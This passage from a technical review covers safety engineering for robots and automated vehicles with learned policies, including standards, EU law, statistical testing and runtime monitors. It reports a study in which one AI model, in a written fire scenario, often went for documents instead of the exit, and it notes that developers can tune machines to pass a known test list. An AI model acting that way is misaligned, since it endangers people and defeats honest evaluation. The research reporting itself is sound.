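These methods assume that someone can write down what the software should do in every case, which nobody can do for a learned policy. "Stop if there is a person ahead" is clear to a human, but no engineer can translate it into complete rules about camera pixels that cover crouching children, people in costumes and a leg behind a pallet. Instead, the training examples act as a partial specification, which doesn't determine what the policy should do in situations that differ from the examples.

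Without a complete specification, the usual software checks lose much of their value. A reviewer cannot trace a requirement to particular lines of code, because a neural network's behavior comes from millions or billions of numerical weights. Measuring how much of the code a test runs also reveals little, because the network does nearly the same arithmetic on every image. A test with one photograph can run almost all of the code without showing how the network will handle the next.

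A learned policy can also make a dangerous error when nothing is broken. For example, the network might mistake a person in a dark coat for a shadow even though the camera and processor are working correctly. A calculation of hardware failure rates would not include this error. Adding a second identical computer would not help, because it would make the same mistake from the same image. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several safeguards that were supposed to be independent.

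Unlike conventional software, learned software has an error rate that developers can measure directly on test data, but even a low error rate can fall far short of what the standards require. At ten images a second, a detector that misses a person in one image out of 10,000 would miss someone about every 17 minutes while people were in view. If every miss counted as a dangerous failure, meeting the PL d limit would mean missing a person no more than once in 36 billion images. Combining successive images gives only limited help, because glare that spoils one image usually spoils the next.

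The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 mentions artificial intelligence only as a way of correcting faults, and recommends against that use from SIL 2 upward.

### Standards for learned components

Carmakers were the first to address errors in equipment that isn't broken. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality," meaning hazards that arise because a system is not good enough at its task or because people misuse it in foreseeable ways. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian from a working camera. They sort driving scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They can reduce the known hazardous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it drives, but they have to search for unknown ones through simulation and road testing. Under the standard, developers choose and justify the target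 that this testing must meet.

ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) extends this work to AI in road vehicles. It treats data as part of the design, so developers must specify what the training and test data should contain, check that the data matches the conditions in which the car will drive, and argue that the errors they still find are acceptable. It is a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement among countries than a full international standard.

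For other machines, the main document is ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report that gives guidance but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards can cover the first class, and the second needs additional methods that engineers can already identify. For the third, no known set of methods is sufficient. The report also distinguishes uses of AI by their effect on safety. A network that decides when to stop a robot is part of a safety function, while a policy that only moves the arm is outside it but can still affect safety indirectly. If the policy swings the arm toward people ten times as often, the protective stop has to work ten times as often and has ten times as many chances to fail. ISO and IEC have been preparing a successor, TS 22440, to turn this guidance into requirements.

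UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, sets no failure rate. Instead, the developer writes a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use. The standard lists hazards and weaknesses that the argument must address. It also calls for an independent assessment and for the developer to keep checking the argument's assumptions against what happens in service. This approach suits new technology because it does not presuppose a particular design, but it depends heavily on the assessor. Leveson, the safety engineer, has warned that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is.

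An industrial robot can comply with ISO 10218, the standard for such robots, without anyone proving that its learned policy is safe. The 2011 edition generally required performance level (PL) d for safety functions. The 2025 revision sets requirements for each function, incorporates earlier guidance on robots that work beside people, and adds cybersecurity. A manufacturer can meet it with conventional functions that limit the arm's speed, force and position whatever the policy commands. This works only if those limits are enough to protect people, which is easier to ensure for an arm bolted to the floor than for a walking robot.

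Aviation regulators are moving more slowly and starting with modest uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, but not those that act without human oversight. It adds "learning assurance" to the usual development process, which involves checking the data, the model's performance on cases it did not train on, and whether the model behaves the same way once installed on the aircraft's computer. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting a joint standard for models that stop learning before certification. None of this relaxes the one-in-a-billion limit, so designers will probably keep learned components away from functions whose failure would be catastrophic, or back them up with conventional ones.

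*Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that safety standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, such as avoiding collisions, and far fewer dealt with standards.

### European law on learned machines

The Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive and applies from 20 January 2027. Mahler (2024) considers the regulation's treatment of robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" a central feature in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*. The regulation does not specify a safety integrity level (SIL) or performance level (PL). Its requirements are absolute. For example, errors in a control system's logic must not lead to hazardous situations. However, it allows for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting these requirements.

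If a machine has self-evolving behavior and works with some autonomy, its control system must not let it act outside its defined task and space. Its owner or maker must be able to correct it at any time. Safety software must also allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded, and the manufacturer must keep that data for a year. These requirements suit a learned policy better than a numerical limit would, because an engineer can enforce a boundary on movement without predicting every choice the policy makes inside it.

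Stricter rules apply when machine learning performs the safety function. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* lists self-evolving safety components among six categories that an outside body must assess. It also lists machines with such systems built in, though the requirement applies only to those systems. A robot that folds towels with a learned policy but protects workers with a conventional scanner would therefore probably not need an outside assessment under this rule, which gives manufacturers a reason to keep machine learning out of the safety function.

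The regulation does not define "self-evolving," which matters because most learned policies stop learning before they go on sale. Intertek (2025), a certification company that would gain business from a broad definition, argues that these frozen models count too, since their behavior came from training. The regulation's wording at least partly contradicts this reading, because it requires manufacturers to consider hazards from the "intended evolution" of a machine's behavior after sale, and a frozen model does not evolve.

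The dispute may make little practical difference at first for a camera that uses a frozen network to detect people. Even under the narrow definition, the camera belongs to another listed category, protective devices that detect people. According to minutes of the EU's Machinery Expert Group (2026), manufacturers can certify products in that category themselves only if they fully apply harmonized standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Until such standards exist for learned detectors, the manufacturer needs an outside body to certify the camera under either definition.

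Official guidance might settle the question, but it is late and will not be legally binding. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that the first four chapters of the European Commission's guide came out in October 2026, on subjects such as cybersecurity and seat belts. At that point, three months before the law takes effect, the group writing the guide had not yet fully agreed on the text about AI safety functions. IBF Solutions also reports that industry has asked to postpone some of the requirements on control systems, including self-evolving ones, because the supporting standards would arrive too late for manufacturers to use.

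The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI used as a safety component in a regulated product, including risk management, data quality control, record keeping, and human oversight. The AI must also have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, but the act sets no figure for either. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed these duties for AI in products until 2 August 2028. Lawmakers gave the late arrival of technical standards as one reason.

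The Omnibus also removed machinery from the products directly subject to the act's duties. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by the same date in 2028. Robots will therefore have to meet the new machinery rules without these additions for about a year and a half. Medical devices remain directly under the AI Act, although the Commission may drop duties that medical device law already covers. If a model of medical AI system is already on sale before August 2028, its maker can keep selling it without meeting the new duties until the maker significantly changes the design. That could discourage manufacturers from making large improvements to older systems.

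Lawmakers also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks, so AI that only automates a task or makes it more efficient doesn't have one. But the definition also includes any component whose malfunction endangers health and safety. A control policy that swings a heavy arm near people has no protective purpose, but its malfunction could injure them. Whether it counts as a safety component may depend on how well the machine's safeguards contain a malfunction.

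### Rules for automated driving

Road law compares automated vehicles with human drivers. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles that aim for automated vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This test is stricter than matching the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. It is also harder to measure, because crash statistics don't separate careful and competent drivers from the rest. The government plans to bring the Act's full system into force in the second half of 2027.

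UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane and distance on motorways without the driver's attention, turns a similar idea into a calculation. It describes a model driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to begin braking. When another car cuts in, the automated car must avoid any crash that this driver could avoid. In January 2026 a UN working party adopted the text of a much broader regulation on automated driving and sent it to the forum for vehicle rules for final adoption. The broader regulation relies on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, and monitoring on the road, rather than a single pass mark.

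The United States has no federal driving test for automated vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and lights. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can act afterward through recalls, and since 2021 it has required companies to report crashes. States decide who may operate on their roads, and some, including California, require permits.

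### Road deaths as an hourly rate

None of these driving rules gives a number that an engineer could compare with a SIL, but an engineer could make a rough estimate from human drivers. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts US road deaths at 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles, down from 1.19 in 2024 and 1.26 in 2023. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 100 million miles take about 3.33 million hours, so the 2025 rate is about 3.3 deaths per ten million hours (3.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour). The 2023 rate would give 3.8 per ten million hours.

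NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) has a newer estimate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, or 3.0 deaths in ten million hours. The full-year 2025 figure is a better basis because the death rate is usually lowest in the first quarter. The assumed speed affects the result more than the choice of year. At 60 miles an hour, the same death rate per mile would produce twice as many deaths per hour, though a given trip would be no more dangerous.

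The result falls between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, the SIL 2 band. But the road figure counts deaths from every cause, including drunkenness, speeding and bad weather, whereas a SIL limits dangerous failures of one safety function and mostly counts broken hardware. The match therefore doesn't show that human drivers perform at SIL 2, or that a driverless car with SIL 2 parts would be as safe as they are.

Converting the death rate for human drivers into a permitted failure rate for each of a car's functions requires knowing how many functions could cause a death and how often a dangerous failure of each one is fatal. If a single function accounts for all the risk and one in a hundred of its dangerous failures kills someone, the car could have 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ such failures an hour and still match the human death rate. That failure rate is too high even for SIL 1. If a hundred functions share the risk equally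 and every dangerous failure is fatal, matching the same death rate allows each function only 3.3 × 10⁻⁹ failures an hour, which requires SIL 4.

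## How much testing does it take to show that failures are rare enough?

A machine can meet a strict failure limit without anyone being able to prove it, because rare failures take a long time to observe. Task failures are usually common enough to measure within days or weeks, but dangerous failures, at the rates safety standards require, are often too rare to measure before a machine goes on sale.

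### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a robot fails each trial with the same unknown probability p, and no trial affects another. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls as p rises. If the robot completes all n trials without failing, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which that chance drops to 5%. Taking logarithms of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the limit is about 3/n.

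After 20 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 15%, or 13.9% by the exact formula, so the robot could still fail about one time in seven. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit falls to 0.1%. That would support a claim of 99.9% reliability per pick, or of meeting the SIL 3 limit of one failure in 1,000 demands for a safety function that is rarely needed.

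For functions in frequent use, SIL 3 allows at most one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Showing that a system meets this limit takes 30 million hours of operation without a dangerous failure. Running day and night, one robot would need about 3,400 years to complete those hours, and a thousand robots would need almost three and a half years. Their software could not change during that time.

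As Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 95% confidence means that a machine whose failure rate exceeds the limit would pass such a test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular machine has a 95% probability of being good enough, which also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand.

Each failure during a test increases the amount of testing needed to show the same failure rate. With one failure in n operations, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to 6.3/n. AgiBot's tablet line had about six failures in 64,828 operations, which gives a 95% upper limit of roughly one task failure in 5,500 operations. If nothing dangerous happened during the line's 64 hours, the same method shows only that it has fewer than one dangerous failure every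 21 hours.

These limits are too optimistic if the trials are not independent. A thousand picks from one bin under one lamp are weaker evidence than a thousand spread over many bins and days. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) finds that assuming independence can make assessors far too confident as tests without failures accumulate. If an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, their confidence can even peak and then fall while no test fails, because a very long run without failures may mean that the tests are all alike.

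### Matching and beating human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report (Kalra and Paddock 2016), calculates how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that their death rate is no higher than the 2013 US rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show this with 95% confidence, a car model would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. The 2025 death rate, 1.10, gives nearly the same distance.

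The calculation assumes that the cars have a constant death rate per mile and drive wherever people do. Kalra and Paddock also treat the human death rate as exactly known, although it is an estimate and has changed over time. Allowing for that uncertainty would increase the number of test miles needed.

Showing that the cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If their true death rate is 20% below the human rate, testers have only an even chance of getting a statistically significant result after 5 billion miles. An 80% chance requires 11 billion miles, which would take the same hundred cars 518 years. If the death rate is only 5% lower, the required distance rises to 215 billion miles.

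The required distance grows so much because 275 million miles are enough only if nobody dies. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. A car that was 20% safer would cause 2.4 on average and have only a 9% chance of causing none. Once deaths occur, testers have to distinguish an average of 2.4 from an average of 3, when chance alone typically moves the count by about 1.5 either way. The expected gap grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the random variation grows only with their square root. After 11 billion miles, human drivers would have caused about 124 deaths and the safer cars about 99. That gap of 25 is two and a half times the typical random variation of ten. Showing an improvement half as large would take roughly four times as many miles.

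Large improvements are easier to prove. Cars with a tenth of the death rate of human driving would have a 74% chance of completing the 275 million miles without a death. Larger fleets also shorten the test. At RAND's assumed speed, 3,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in five months, though 11 billion miles would take them 17 years. But a company running 3,000 cars has probably already begun the public service that the test was meant to justify.

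### The older impossibility arguments

Software engineers had already met this problem in aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, NASA, 1993) describes a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. One copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before its first failure. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years, and a single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate.

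Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't shorten the test enough. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analyzed, five successive fixes reduced the share of inputs on which a program failed from 98% to 0.08%. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft target, and finding the 23rd alone would take 340,000 years. Progress slows because testers tend to find the most troublesome bugs first, and the rest can take far longer to appear. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

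Several teams could instead write separate versions of the program, and the system could use the output that most versions agree on. Suppose there are three versions, each fails on one run in a million, and the system runs once a second. If the versions fail independently, two will fail together about once in 93 million hours. If they tend to fail on the same inputs, the system's chance of failing in any hour could be as high as 1%. Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict. Tests can reveal frequent shared failures, but a century of testing would probably miss one that occurs once in ten million hours.

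Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, calculated how likely a system is to keep running after a test without failures. One way to represent a tester with no prior knowledge is to treat every failure rate λ as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the tester weights each rate by exp(−λt₀), the chance that a system with that rate would have lasted that long. Averaging over the rates with these weights gives a chance of t₀ / (t₀ + t) that the system will last another t hours.

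A system that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of lasting that long again. After a thousand failure-free hours, it therefore has an even chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. Showing an even chance of a billion failure-free hours requires first observing a billion.

A tester with good reasons to trust the system can predict further ahead, but the prediction then rests mainly on those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini describe a tester who wants to show that a system has an even chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only a thousand. The tester practically has to believe the million-hour figure before the test begins.

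A development method's good record gives only modest support for believing that the next system built with it will be reliable enough. If the method has succeeded all n times it has been used, and the assessor starts with no view of its success rate, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in a row, there is still a one-in-twelve chance that the next system will fall short.

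Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited the argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and found its basic message still valid, but they rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can prove. The reliability that testing can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and how much engineers know about similar systems. IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing, most strongly at SIL 4, but *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that the standard also acknowledges how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability with such tests.

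### What prior evidence can add

Conservative Bayesian inference lets an assessor count earlier evidence without exaggerating it. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives every possible failure rate a starting probability and updates these probabilities with the test results. When the test produces no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on details of the starting probabilities that the assessor had no good reason to choose. In the conservative version developed by Zhao and colleagues, the assessor states only what the evidence supports, such as 90% confidence that a car meets its design goal. The calculation then uses the starting probabilities that give the least favorable answer while still fitting that statement.

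Let θ be the assessor's confidence, before road testing, that the failure rate is no higher than a goal ε. If the car then drives n miles without a failure, the assessor's confidence that the rate is below a less demanding limit p is at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

In this worst case, the car either barely meets its goal or is slightly worse than the limit. The table applies the formula to RAND's death rate for human driving, with a goal of one hundredth of that rate.

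| Confidence in the goal before road tests | Death-free miles needed for 95% confidence in matching human drivers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | none |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs only a quarter of RAND's mileage, but one who starts with 10% needs about 70% more than RAND's. The starting confidence therefore has to be justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on simulations, the record of similar systems, and checks on simple safety subsystems, such as one that brings the car to a stop. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for development methods would require eight successes in eight comparable projects to justify 90% confidence, and a new kind of robot may not have that many comparable projects.

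A single death would raise the required 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, if the assessor assumes that no car could do better than 10⁻¹⁵ deaths per mile, the paper's example. In the least favorable case, a car that meets its goal is almost perfect, so a death is strong evidence that the car misses the goal.

The records also have to distinguish between kinds of failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a car's planned movement. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor makes two needless interventions and misses two necessary ones. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would not show how many were of the more dangerous kind. The paper shows that even deliberately cautious use of such incomplete data can make a system look safer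 than it is.

Sorting the failures correctly can be difficult. If the monitor brakes and no crash follows, analysts can't tell from that alone whether braking was necessary. They have to work out what would have happened without the braking, including how other road users would have reacted.

### When old evidence still counts

All these calculations assume that the machine and its surroundings stay the same. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states the strict rule that tests support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. If a fleet drives 275 million miles in a year but receives new software every month, each version drives about 23 million miles. Driving that far without a death shows only that the version's death rate is no more than 12 times the human rate.

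A bug fix can make a system less safe by introducing a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no upper limit on how much harm a bad fix can do, and that only a long run without failures afterward can give high confidence in the repair. Retraining a learned policy to correct one behavior can alter others, so testers also need to check behaviors the developer didn't mean to change.

A new city or factory layout can also change the failure rate, even if the software stays the same. Suppose a robot completes 3,000 clean trials in a factory where 1% of the parts are shiny. Only about 30 of the trials involved shiny parts, so the robot could still fail on one in ten shiny parts. In another factory where 10% of the parts are shiny, the old trials would support an upper limit of about 1% on the overall failure rate, rather than the original 0.1%. The testers can use the old trials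 only because they know which parts the robot handled and how the mix differs.

Zhao and colleagues handle such changes by treating the old and new failure rates as separate unknowns. The old miles count as evidence about the new rate only as far as the assessor can justify a link between the two, such as a reason to believe that the new roads are less demanding. Old evidence may also remain useful after the learned software changes if a conventional safety subsystem limits the car's overall failure rate. That subsystem would still have to cope with any new errors the learned software makes.

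Ando proposes one set of tests for when a robot moves to a new site and another for when it is updated. The update tests would cover changes to the robot's prompts, maps and safety monitors as well as its model, and would check the robot's timing as well as its success rate. Ando also suggests that robotics papers state which of these tests the researchers did not run, so that readers do not mistake a result from one site for evidence about others.

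### Substitutes for the missing miles

Simulation adds test miles quickly. By 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion miles, about 500 times as many as its cars had driven on roads. Simulated miles are evidence of reliability only if the simulated car fails when a real one would. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that faster computers had made very long tests possible, but that the main doubt was now whether the test equipment is correct and can recognize a wrong answer. If a simulator leaves out a kind of glare that blinds the cameras, running more simulated miles will not reveal the failures that glare causes.

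Some robot simulators are learned models that predict video of what will happen after a command. *MIRABENCH* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 configurations of such models, partly by altering commands so that the robot should fail, for example by gripping too weakly or letting go too soon. The models often showed the task succeeding anyway, probably because they were trained mostly on successful demonstrations. Larger models were not reliably better at following commands, and how realistic a video looked was a poor guide to whether its predicted outcome was right. A developer who used such a simulator to estimate a robot's failure rate would probably underestimate it.

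Running tests faster than real time helps most with systems that rarely make decisions. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system with one input a day could reach the aircraft target in 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. Flight software with ten inputs a second would need 1.1 million years. A policy that processes camera images many times a second is closer to the flight software, while a rarely used emergency stop is closer to the system with one input a day. The faster tests still have to represent real conditions of use.

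Testers can also stage rare events deliberately. Suppose another vehicle cuts in dangerously close once in a million miles. If a car handles 3,000 staged cut-ins without a crash, testers can be about 95% confident that it crashes in fewer than 0.1% of close cut-ins, which means less than one such crash per billion miles. Ordinary driving would take three billion miles to show this. In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues applied this idea by training simulated road users to make dangerous moves around the car under test. The method depends on knowing how often each danger occurs on real roads. If close cut-ins are really ten times as common, the upper limit on crashes per mile is also ten times as high. The result doesn't cover dangers that the testers did not think to include.

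Scenario tests, in which a machine must handle a list of typical or difficult situations, depend on the list representing real use. A developer can also tune a machine to pass a known list without making it better in other situations. Salako and Muhammad cite an argument that these tests still need a sounder statistical basis for deciding when to stop testing and for estimating how much risk remains and how closely a simulation matches reality.

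Testers can use less severe events as a proxy for deaths because such events are far more common. The table gives Kalra and Paddock's estimates of the miles needed at 95% confidence.

| What testers want to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, if no such event occurs | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
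| Rate 20% below the human rate, with an 80% chance of detecting it | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Using crashes to judge the risk of death assumes that a driverless car's crashes are as likely to kill as a human driver's. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for every death. A car with a quarter as many crashes would kill just as many people if each crash was four times as likely to be fatal. The comparison with human drivers is also uncertain because people fail to report 60% of crashes, according to one estimate that Kalra and Paddock cite.

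The number of times a human takes over from the car is an even weaker proxy, because it depends on how cautious the human is. Zhao and colleagues argue against basing safety decisions on a decline in takeovers, although they consider such trends useful for planning.

Sequential tests of robot policies can save trials because testers check the evidence after each attempt and stop once it is strong enough. Suppose testers want to know whether a robot fails 1% of the time or 5%, with at most about a 5% chance of error either way. A standard sequential test accepts the 1% figure after 72 trials without a failure, and each failure adds about 39 trials to that requirement. Two failures in the first eight trials lead it to reject the 1% figure. A test with a fixed number of trials would need about 180.

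Testers have to choose the stopping rule in advance, because stopping an ordinary test when the results look good makes a false success more likely. They also have to keep conditions the same from trial to trial. Sequential testing is useful for task failures, but it saves little testing for very rare dangerous ones, because at the same error rates even a run without failures has to last nearly as long as the 3/n rule requires.

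A safety case can combine all these kinds of evidence, but its argument must have no important gaps. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 1993 that combining evidence allows stronger claims, but that these would often still be several orders of magnitude short of what the most critical systems need. In 2011 they called it "astonishing" that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices proves about a finished system. Evidence on the reliability of formal proofs was also poor, because nobody was recording how often properties that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Ando adds that existing safety cases do not adequately cover changes in a learned policy's behavior after new prompts or updates.

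Companies can also collect the missing miles in service, starting with a small fleet and expanding it as the evidence grows. Salako and Muhammad describe a method called "confidence bootstrapping," which uses safe operation so far to calculate how much further operation is likely to be safe. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a company with no prior evidence could add only about 5% to the miles already driven if it wanted to keep a 95% chance of no failure in the next stage. Stronger prior evidence would allow faster growth, as long as the vehicles and conditions stayed similar. Littlewood and Strigini accept that society might set looser requirements for a system at the start of its service life, but they regard that as a political decision about acceptable risk that technical evidence can't settle.

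## How can a machine with an unreliable learned part be made safe?

Testing can rarely prove that a learned policy is safe enough, so engineers usually design the machine to depend on the policy as little as possible for safety. The policy proposes actions, and a simpler, separately verified system limits or stops them. A basic version is a scanner that halts a robot arm when somebody approaches. More elaborate versions, called runtime assurance, check every command before it reaches the motors. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends runtime assurance as a complement to testing and verification.

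### The Simplex architecture

The best-known form of runtime assurance is the Simplex architecture. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with list sorting. Suppose engineers can prove that a slow sorting program is correct, but can't prove it for a much faster one. They can still use the fast program if a small, verified program allows it only to rearrange items and then checks that the result is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead. The output is always correct and usually fast.

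A robot's commands are harder to check than a sorted list because there is no simple test of whether a movement is correct. Simplex instead tests whether the machine could still recover after carrying out the command. It has three parts:

- a high-performance controller, such as a learned policy, which nobody has proved safe
- a safe controller, which does something simple such as braking
- a monitor, which decides which of them controls the machine

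The unproven part can also be a person. Sha's example is a pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. Nobody can verify the patient's judgment, but the pump still has to be safe when the patient presses the button too often. The Boeing 777 applies the principle to software. Its normal flight controller is complex and efficient, and its secondary controller uses 747 control laws that had been in service for over 25 years. Sha writes that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within conditions the secondary one can handle.

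### How the monitor decides

Harm can become unavoidable before anything has visibly gone wrong. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car moving at 100 miles an hour toward a wall two feet away. It has not crashed, but no controller can prevent the crash. The monitor therefore has to keep the machine within its safe set, the states from which the safe controller can avoid harm indefinitely.

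For a cart heading toward a wall at distance d, with brakes that slow it at a rate a, the safe set contains every speed up to √(2ad). If the cart can brake at 2 m/s², it may travel at up to 2 m/s when it is a meter from the wall, but only 1 m/s at 25 centimeters. Many times a second, the monitor predicts the speed and distance that would result from the policy's next command. If they lie inside the safe set, the monitor lets the command through. Otherwise, the cart brakes. The cart starts in the safe set, and both accepted commands and braking keep it there, so it never hits the wall, however bad the policy is.

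That proof holds only if its assumptions about the brakes, the floor and the sensors are correct. If the floor is wet and the cart brakes half as hard as the model predicts, the monitor will intervene too late. Engineers can add a buffer, but a larger buffer makes the monitor stop the cart more often when it is in no danger.

Few machines have a safe set as simple as the cart's. For a walking robot with dozens of joints, engineers may be able to compute only a small part of the safe set, so the monitor has to reject many harmless commands. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, identify this as the main limit on how much freedom Simplex can give a high-performance controller. They developed a way to certify a larger safe set and report that their method kept a mobile robot safe while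 a controller trained by imitation steered it along a path.

Another solution is to simulate the safe controller while the machine is running. Before accepting a command, the monitor checks that the machine could still brake to a halt afterward without hitting anything. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that with such checks even the backup controller need not be proved safe in advance. The machine keeps the last escape route that passed the check and follows it if the backup fails to find a new one. In the paper's simulations of groups of F-16s, neural networks prevented collisions even though they sometimes produced unsafe commands.

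A safety filter changes the policy's command by the smallest amount that keeps the machine in its safe set, instead of switching to another controller. Hobbs and colleagues expect this to be smoother than switching, which can jerk the machine back and forth between two controllers and wear out its motors. But Jäger and colleagues report that filters can also cause such chattering.

### How good the protection has to be

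In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. A runtime assurance system called Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system works regardless of how the pilot, or a learned policy, chooses commands.

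Auto GCAS also shows how much false alarms matter. Its designers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering with the pilot second, and preventing collisions third. To find out what pilots would regard as interference, researchers had them dive toward the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided the system should normally act only in the last 1.5 seconds before recovery became impossible. One pilot in a later study said that a single needless pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

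As with a protective stop, a monitor has more chances to fail if the policy errs more often. If a policy proposes a dangerous movement once an hour and the protection fails on one in 1,000, a dangerous movement gets through every 1,000 hours. To reduce that to once in a million hours, engineers must make the policy or the protection 1,000 times more reliable, or split the improvement between them. Hobbs and colleagues therefore say that runtime assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

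A monitor can miss many failures when it tries to recognize that a learned policy is failing, rather than check a distance or speed. If a sorting arm fails once in 100 picks and the detector misses 3% of those failures, about the same share as Agia's Sentinel missed in its tests, the arm has an undetected failure about every nine hours. If the detector also raises an alarm on 5% of successful picks, it would raise 97 true alarms and 495 false ones in 10,000 picks. Staff would soon learn that about five alarms in six are false.

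General-purpose AI models know something about nearly everything, but some can still misjudge an unusual danger. In *Before We Trust Them*, Han, Seo and colleagues (2026) gave several models a written description of a fire and asked which of four directions to take. The harder version mentioned important thesis materials elsewhere in the building. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the exit in only 67 of 100 runs and usually went for the documents in the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5 and the older Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the exit in all 100 runs, which is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 3%.

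Newer models have replaced all of these, and results from one written scenario may not hold for a robot in a burning building. But a newer model did worse than its predecessor, so a developer who upgrades the model behind a robot's safety judgments cannot assume the robot has become safer.

Conventional monitors make few such mistakes because they check much less. According to *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), most driving monitors guard against collisions and leaving the road, but not against commands that make the trip impossible to finish. Similarly, a monitor that limits a robot arm's speed and force would not stop it from handing a patient the wrong medicine. Preventing that would require a separate check, such as a barcode scan.

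### Protective stops and force limits

In a factory, the protection around a robot arm is usually simpler than a full Simplex system. A laser scanner or light curtain detects when someone comes too close, and a safety controller slows or stops the arm. Engineers call this speed and separation monitoring. The arm must stop before the person can reach it, so the required distance depends on how fast the person and the arm move and how long the arm takes to react and brake.

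ISO/TS 15066, the specification for robots that work beside people, adds up six terms, which *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives as:

Sₚ = Sₕ + Sᵣ + Sₛ + C + Z_d + Z_r

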